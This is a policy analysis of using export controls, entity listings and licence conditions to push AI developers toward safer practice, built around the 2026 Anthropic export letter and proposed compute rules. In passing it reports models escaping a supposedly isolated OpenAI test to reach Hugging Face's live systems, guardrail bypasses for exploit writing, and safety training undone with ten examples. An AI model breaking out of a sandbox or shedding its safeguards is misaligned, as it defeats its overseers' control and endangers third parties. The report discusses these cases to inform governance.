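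An earlier case in the United Arab Emirates suggests that such bargaining can work. With the US government's encouragement, G42, the country's leading AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. G42 wanted American chips and knew what it had to give up to get them. However, this concession served American security and had little to do with how safely G42 developed AI.

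### Punishing companies or setting conditions

The precedents differ in whether a buyer could know the requirements in advance and meet them:

| Precedent | Type | What a buyer could do to keep or gain access |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang listings | Punishment of named parties | Ask for removal, with no published list of steps to take |
| NSO Group | Punishment of named parties | The same |
| EU Article 5 | Control on a use | Show that the tool is not for repression |
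| Nuclear suppliers' rule | Condition | Accept inspection of all nuclear material |
| Data-centre validated end users | Condition | Share information and accept visits |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Condition for most countries, near-ban for some | Meet security standards and limits on where chips go |

Listing a company can lead it to reform if officials explain what it must do to be removed. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for managing internet traffic, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products to censor websites and target activists. BIS removed Sandvine eight months later, after the company had reorganised its management, added human-rights experts, promised 1% of its profits to protecting internet freedom, left 32 countries and said it was leaving 24 more. Sandvine changed far more than NSO has, and much faster. It also depended more on American suppliers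 and customers, so the same approach might achieve less with a Chinese company that can buy from domestic suppliers.

Another weakness of conditions is that the government can withdraw the reward from a buyer that has met them. Samsung and SK Hynix had held validated end-user status for their chip factories in China for years. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would end that status. It did not accuse either company of breaking the terms, but said it was closing a loophole, and it later gave them annual licences instead. A data-centre company deciding whether to spend heavily on security in return for chips would have to consider that the next administration might not honour the bargain.

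## Could entity lists and end-use controls make AI development safer?

In June 2026 the US government used an export control to make an American AI developer tighten the safeguards on its models. The control lasted less than three weeks, and it is probably the closest any government has come to using these tools for AI safety. Researchers have proposed more permanent versions that would let developers anywhere get large numbers of chips only if they met certain limits or standards. Governments would have to decide what counts as safe, find a way to check it, and convince developers in rival countries that safety was the real aim.

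### The Anthropic letters

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

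Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' guardrails and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

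Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

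The government therefore got safety commitments quickly, but on doubtful legal grounds. The letter contradicted BIS's long-standing position that remote use of software was not an export. It also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, although the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

The commitments mostly concern misuse, where security and safety overlap. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), another developer, OpenAI, had an accident the following month while testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. A letter requiring licences for foreign customers would not have prevented this, because OpenAI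 was running the test internally.

### Listing dangerous developers

BIS could add foreign developers to the Entity List for dangerous conduct, such as releasing a model that helps attackers or hiding a serious accident. Government testers could supply some of the evidence. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot released the model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

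That might give BIS the "specific and articulable facts" it needs for a listing. But the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so the comparison does not show which developer is more careful. BIS would need a test of each model as customers receive it.

A listing would often come too late. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of launch, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Listing Moonshot afterwards could only make its next model harder to train, and Moonshot already needed a licence for advanced chips because it is a Chinese company. Z.ai had been on the Entity List for 17 months when Anthropic switched off its own models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released a new open model, GLM-5.2, the next day.

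Listing would be a stronger threat to a developer in Europe or the Gulf that relied on American chips and had no domestic substitute. The Canadian company Sandvine quickly changed its business after BIS listed it. Developers would have more reason to behave well if BIS published what conduct would get them listed and what would get them removed. But BIS cannot list American companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not face this penalty for the same conduct.

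### Requiring a licence for unsafe training

An end-use rule could apply before a model exists. For example, it could require sellers to get a licence to supply chips for a large training run unless the developer has the safeguards specified in the rule.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter system that would let governments halt all AI training above a set amount of computing. Export controls would determine which buyers could get chips and how many. Cloud providers would check the identity and plans of large customers, and the chips might eventually enforce limits directly.

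Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as an example of a starting limit. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 50 times as many to train Grok 4, so a limit at that level would forbid today's leading models rather than make their training safer. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to limit computing because safety tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. They would use tests to adjust the limit, lowering it when developers learned to reach the same performance with less computing.

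The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty in 2025 with an even lower limit of 10^24 operations. The November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent enough chips to exceed that limit in under six weeks, without its provider needing a licence.

A rule based on safeguards could allow larger training runs, but officials would still need to know who was doing them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to verify their customers, as banks do, and to report high-risk ones. Ansari explains that providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the limit, without needing to look at the customer's code or data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues suggested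 that providers could also help verify that developers were following the rules, and in some cases cut off those that were not.

### Rewriting the November rule

The November 2026 rule already covers large rentals, so it is a useful starting point for a safety rule. Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Munich, which will rent them all to Larch AI, a fictional developer. The chips' combined TPP is about 15.8 million, above the limit of 12 million.

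Under the rewritten rule, Larch's treatment would depend on whether it had tests for dangerous abilities, a system for reporting serious incidents, and protection against theft of its model weights. The location of its headquarters would not matter.

| Question | November rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers trigger the licence requirement? | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a country of concern | AI developers anywhere that lack the safeguards |
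| What does the seller check? | The size of the rental and the customer's ownership | The size of the rental, its purpose and the developer's certificate |
| Who supplies the evidence? | The customer, company registers and data firms | An approved certifier |
| What could change later? | Ownership, headquarters or the size of the rental | Safety practice, possibly without any outward sign |

#### What the seller would need to know

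Replacing the headquarters test with the words "lacks safeguards" would not work. The requirement depends on what the seller knows, and a server maker that has heard nothing about Larch's safety tests doesn't know that they are missing. BIS could instead require a licence unless Larch had a current certificate. The server maker could then check a public register, much as it checks the Entity List.

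It would also need to know what Larch planned to do. A weather office might rent 1,000 H100s too, and testing its forecasts for dangerous abilities would make little sense. An exemption for such users would depend on what customers say they are doing, as the current exemption for recommender systems does.

Counting total operations would help to exclude smaller projects. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 40% efficiency, Larch would need this long to reach that amount:

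10^25 ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.40) ≈ 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

A three-month rental would therefore stay well below the EU threshold, even though it exceeds the November rule's speed limit. The data centre could keep a running total and ask for a certificate only when Larch approached the threshold.

#### Who would certify it

Larch could certify itself, but a company willing to skip safety tests might also lie about them. Government institutes are more credible, and the K3 assessment shows that they can test a finished model within a week. But Larch needs the certificate before it trains the model, so a certifier would have to examine Larch's procedures instead, including when it runs tests, who can stop the training and who can copy the weights.

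That requires access to Larch's staff and computers. If Larch were Chinese, Beijing might deny foreign inspectors that access. A Chinese certifier could do the work, but BIS would then have to decide whether to trust it.

The main objection to this design is that safety practice is harder to observe than ownership. A certifier could reduce the problem by focusing on safeguards that leave records, such as test results, access logs and incident reports, but it would still learn little about how seriously managers took the results.

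#### When the developer changes its practice

Suppose Larch gets its certificate in January and stops testing in June to finish its model sooner. That might be discovered only through an inspection, a whistleblower or an accident, whereas a change of ownership would normally appear in a company register.

If the certifier then withdrew the certificate, BIS would want the Munich data centre to get a licence or stop serving Larch. BIS would face the same legal doubts as it does over older rentals, because the chips, the customer and the work would not have changed.

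Certificates and licences that expired every few months would partly solve the problem for new deals. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a technical version, in which a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops until a regulator renews its permission. They think manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update within a year, but that it would not resist tampering well.

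Larch would also keep the weights it had already trained, and it could continue training by reducing its rental to 757 H100s, just below the limit. The remaining training would take about a third longer.

### Attaching safety conditions to licences

BIS could instead ask about safeguards when a buyer applies for a licence. It already attaches demanding conditions to some chip sales. Its January 2026 policy for H200s requires applicants to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must also describe the buyer's physical security, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A cloud company that buys the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not mentioned in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

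BIS is therefore already regulating what some Chinese companies do with the models trained on licensed chips. The conditions are meant to prevent diversion, but officials could use the same procedure to require safety tests and incident reports. The Anthropic agreement was similar, except that Anthropic wanted permission to supply its models rather than to buy chips. Lutnick wrote in the letter of 26 June that he had found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

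This looks like the most workable of the three designs. The developer has to provide the evidence, which makes more sense than expecting a server salesperson to find it. Officials can ask more of a company training a leading model than of a carmaker. Because leading developers keep buying new chips, BIS could also regularly check whether they had kept earlier promises.

However, BIS can attach conditions only where it requires a licence, which now mainly means China, other countries of concern and the five diversion-risk countries. To cover a careless developer in Germany, BIS would have to bring back something like the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing.

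Some researchers would make the conditions part of an agreement between countries. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and use export controls to stop other countries from undercutting these commitments. Ansari describes a related proposal by Haydn Belfield that includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and an international agency for AI. Both proposals start with rules for the supplying countries' own developers, which American export law mostly cannot provide.

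### The gap at home

The Anthropic letter shows that, if courts accept its reading of the law, BIS can put pressure on American developers through their foreign customers and employees. That gives BIS considerable power over who may use a model, but less over how a developer trains and tests it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that the government resorts to "ad hoc legal contortions" because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. An executive order of June 2026 allows, but does not require, developers to give the government early access to new models for up to 30 days. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A foreign developer could still reasonably object that it must pass an inspection to get American chips while an American competitor does not have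 to.

A federal law that imposed the same duties on American developers would be the best answer. Until there is one, BIS could borrow a standard from the EU. The AI Act requires developers of models above the 10^25 threshold to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, so the standard would be harder to dismiss as an invention for blocking Chinese companies. Enforcement would need more work because, as Ansari points out, no jurisdiction can independently verify a developer's claim about how much computing it used.

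### Would anyone believe the aim was safety?

Even some Americans suspected another motive behind the Anthropic letter. Just Security notes that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and that Commerce did not explain why it had singled out one company. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required.

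A Chinese developer would have stronger grounds for suspicion, since BIS openly says it wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. Just Security suggests that Commerce state publicly what threat it is addressing, what a company must do to resolve it, and whether other models could face the same treatment. That would help, but developers would probably pay more attention to BIS's decisions. The most convincing decisions would be to refuse chips to a careless developer in an allied country and approve them for a careful one in China.

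The second of those decisions conflicts with American security policy. Officials cannot credibly offer China's developers the best chips in return for good conduct while maintaining that those developers should not have them at all. For now, officials could make such an offer only for chips they are already willing to license, such as the H200.

China could also copy the method. If it revived its suspended rare-earth rules, which covered some AI research, it could require a safety certificate from a Chinese agency. Washington would probably call that a pretext, even if the certificate involved the same tests as an American one. Before adopting a safety condition, American officials should consider whether they would accept it from Beijing.

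### Pushing developers and users elsewhere

Other suppliers quickly used the Anthropic shutdown to market their own models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai promoted its open model as free of borders, while the Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. This evidence shows more about what sellers think customers want than about how many have switched.

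Woodward and Rogoyski expect repeated restrictions on AI to encourage other countries to build their own alternatives, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies.

The move to other suppliers could make AI less safe if users left monitored services for models they run themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The method worked on an open model and on a closed one that customers were allowed to adapt, but only the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and withdraw access.

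Gomes argues that the effect of a restriction depends on what people can use instead. If governments offer affordable computing in monitored data centres, more activity stays where someone can check it. A safety condition could achieve the same result by making certified access cheaper and more reliable than smuggled or unmonitored chips, though people determined to avoid oversight would still look elsewhere.

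Advanced chips are harder to replace than models, so buyers have fewer ways to avoid conditions on chips. This advantage may be shrinking. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* describes a Chinese model released in June 2026 that may match Mythos on cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that companies will get around any single control and recommends several layers of controls, including limits on computing for training.

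### More time or a faster race

Supporters of strict chip controls argue that a larger American lead would give American developers time to test their models carefully without being overtaken. Rhodium Group's forecasts suggest that strict enforcement could produce such a lead, but export controls do not require developers to spend the extra time on safety. American developers also compete with each other, and they would still face that pressure no matter how far behind their Chinese rivals were.

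Controls could also make Chinese developers less careful. A company that is short of chips may use them for training instead of safety tests, although there is little direct evidence that this has happened. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* calls China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips aggressive. If that drive succeeds, Chinese developers will have little reason to accept American safety conditions.

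The technology for checking compliance with a strict agreement is not ready. Ansari cites an estimate that building reliable limits and meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of those chips into use would take another four. By then, the United States and its allies may no longer control the supply of advanced chips. Using that control to deny China chips now may leave them with less of it to enforce a safety agreement later.

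In September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* presents the dialogue as a way out of a growing conflict over access to models.

The United States and China may find it hard to agree on what to discuss. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial exchanges, says the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently. Chinese participants tend to raise practical matters such as American chip restrictions, model registration and content rules.

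Their interest in chips means that Washington could offer to license more of them in return for inspections and incident reports, under a standard that both governments had agreed to and that also bound American developers. Beijing would then have less reason to call the condition a pretext. Avellar and Grunewald note that the methods they propose for checking chip exports could also help monitor an international agreement. But American trade negotiators would have to avoid bargaining with the condition, and they have already used chip restrictions to bargain for rare earths.

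BIS could run a small trial under the H200 policy by approving larger orders for Chinese buyers that agree to report serious incidents to a body both governments accept. Few companies are likely to take up the offer while Beijing discourages them from buying H200s.
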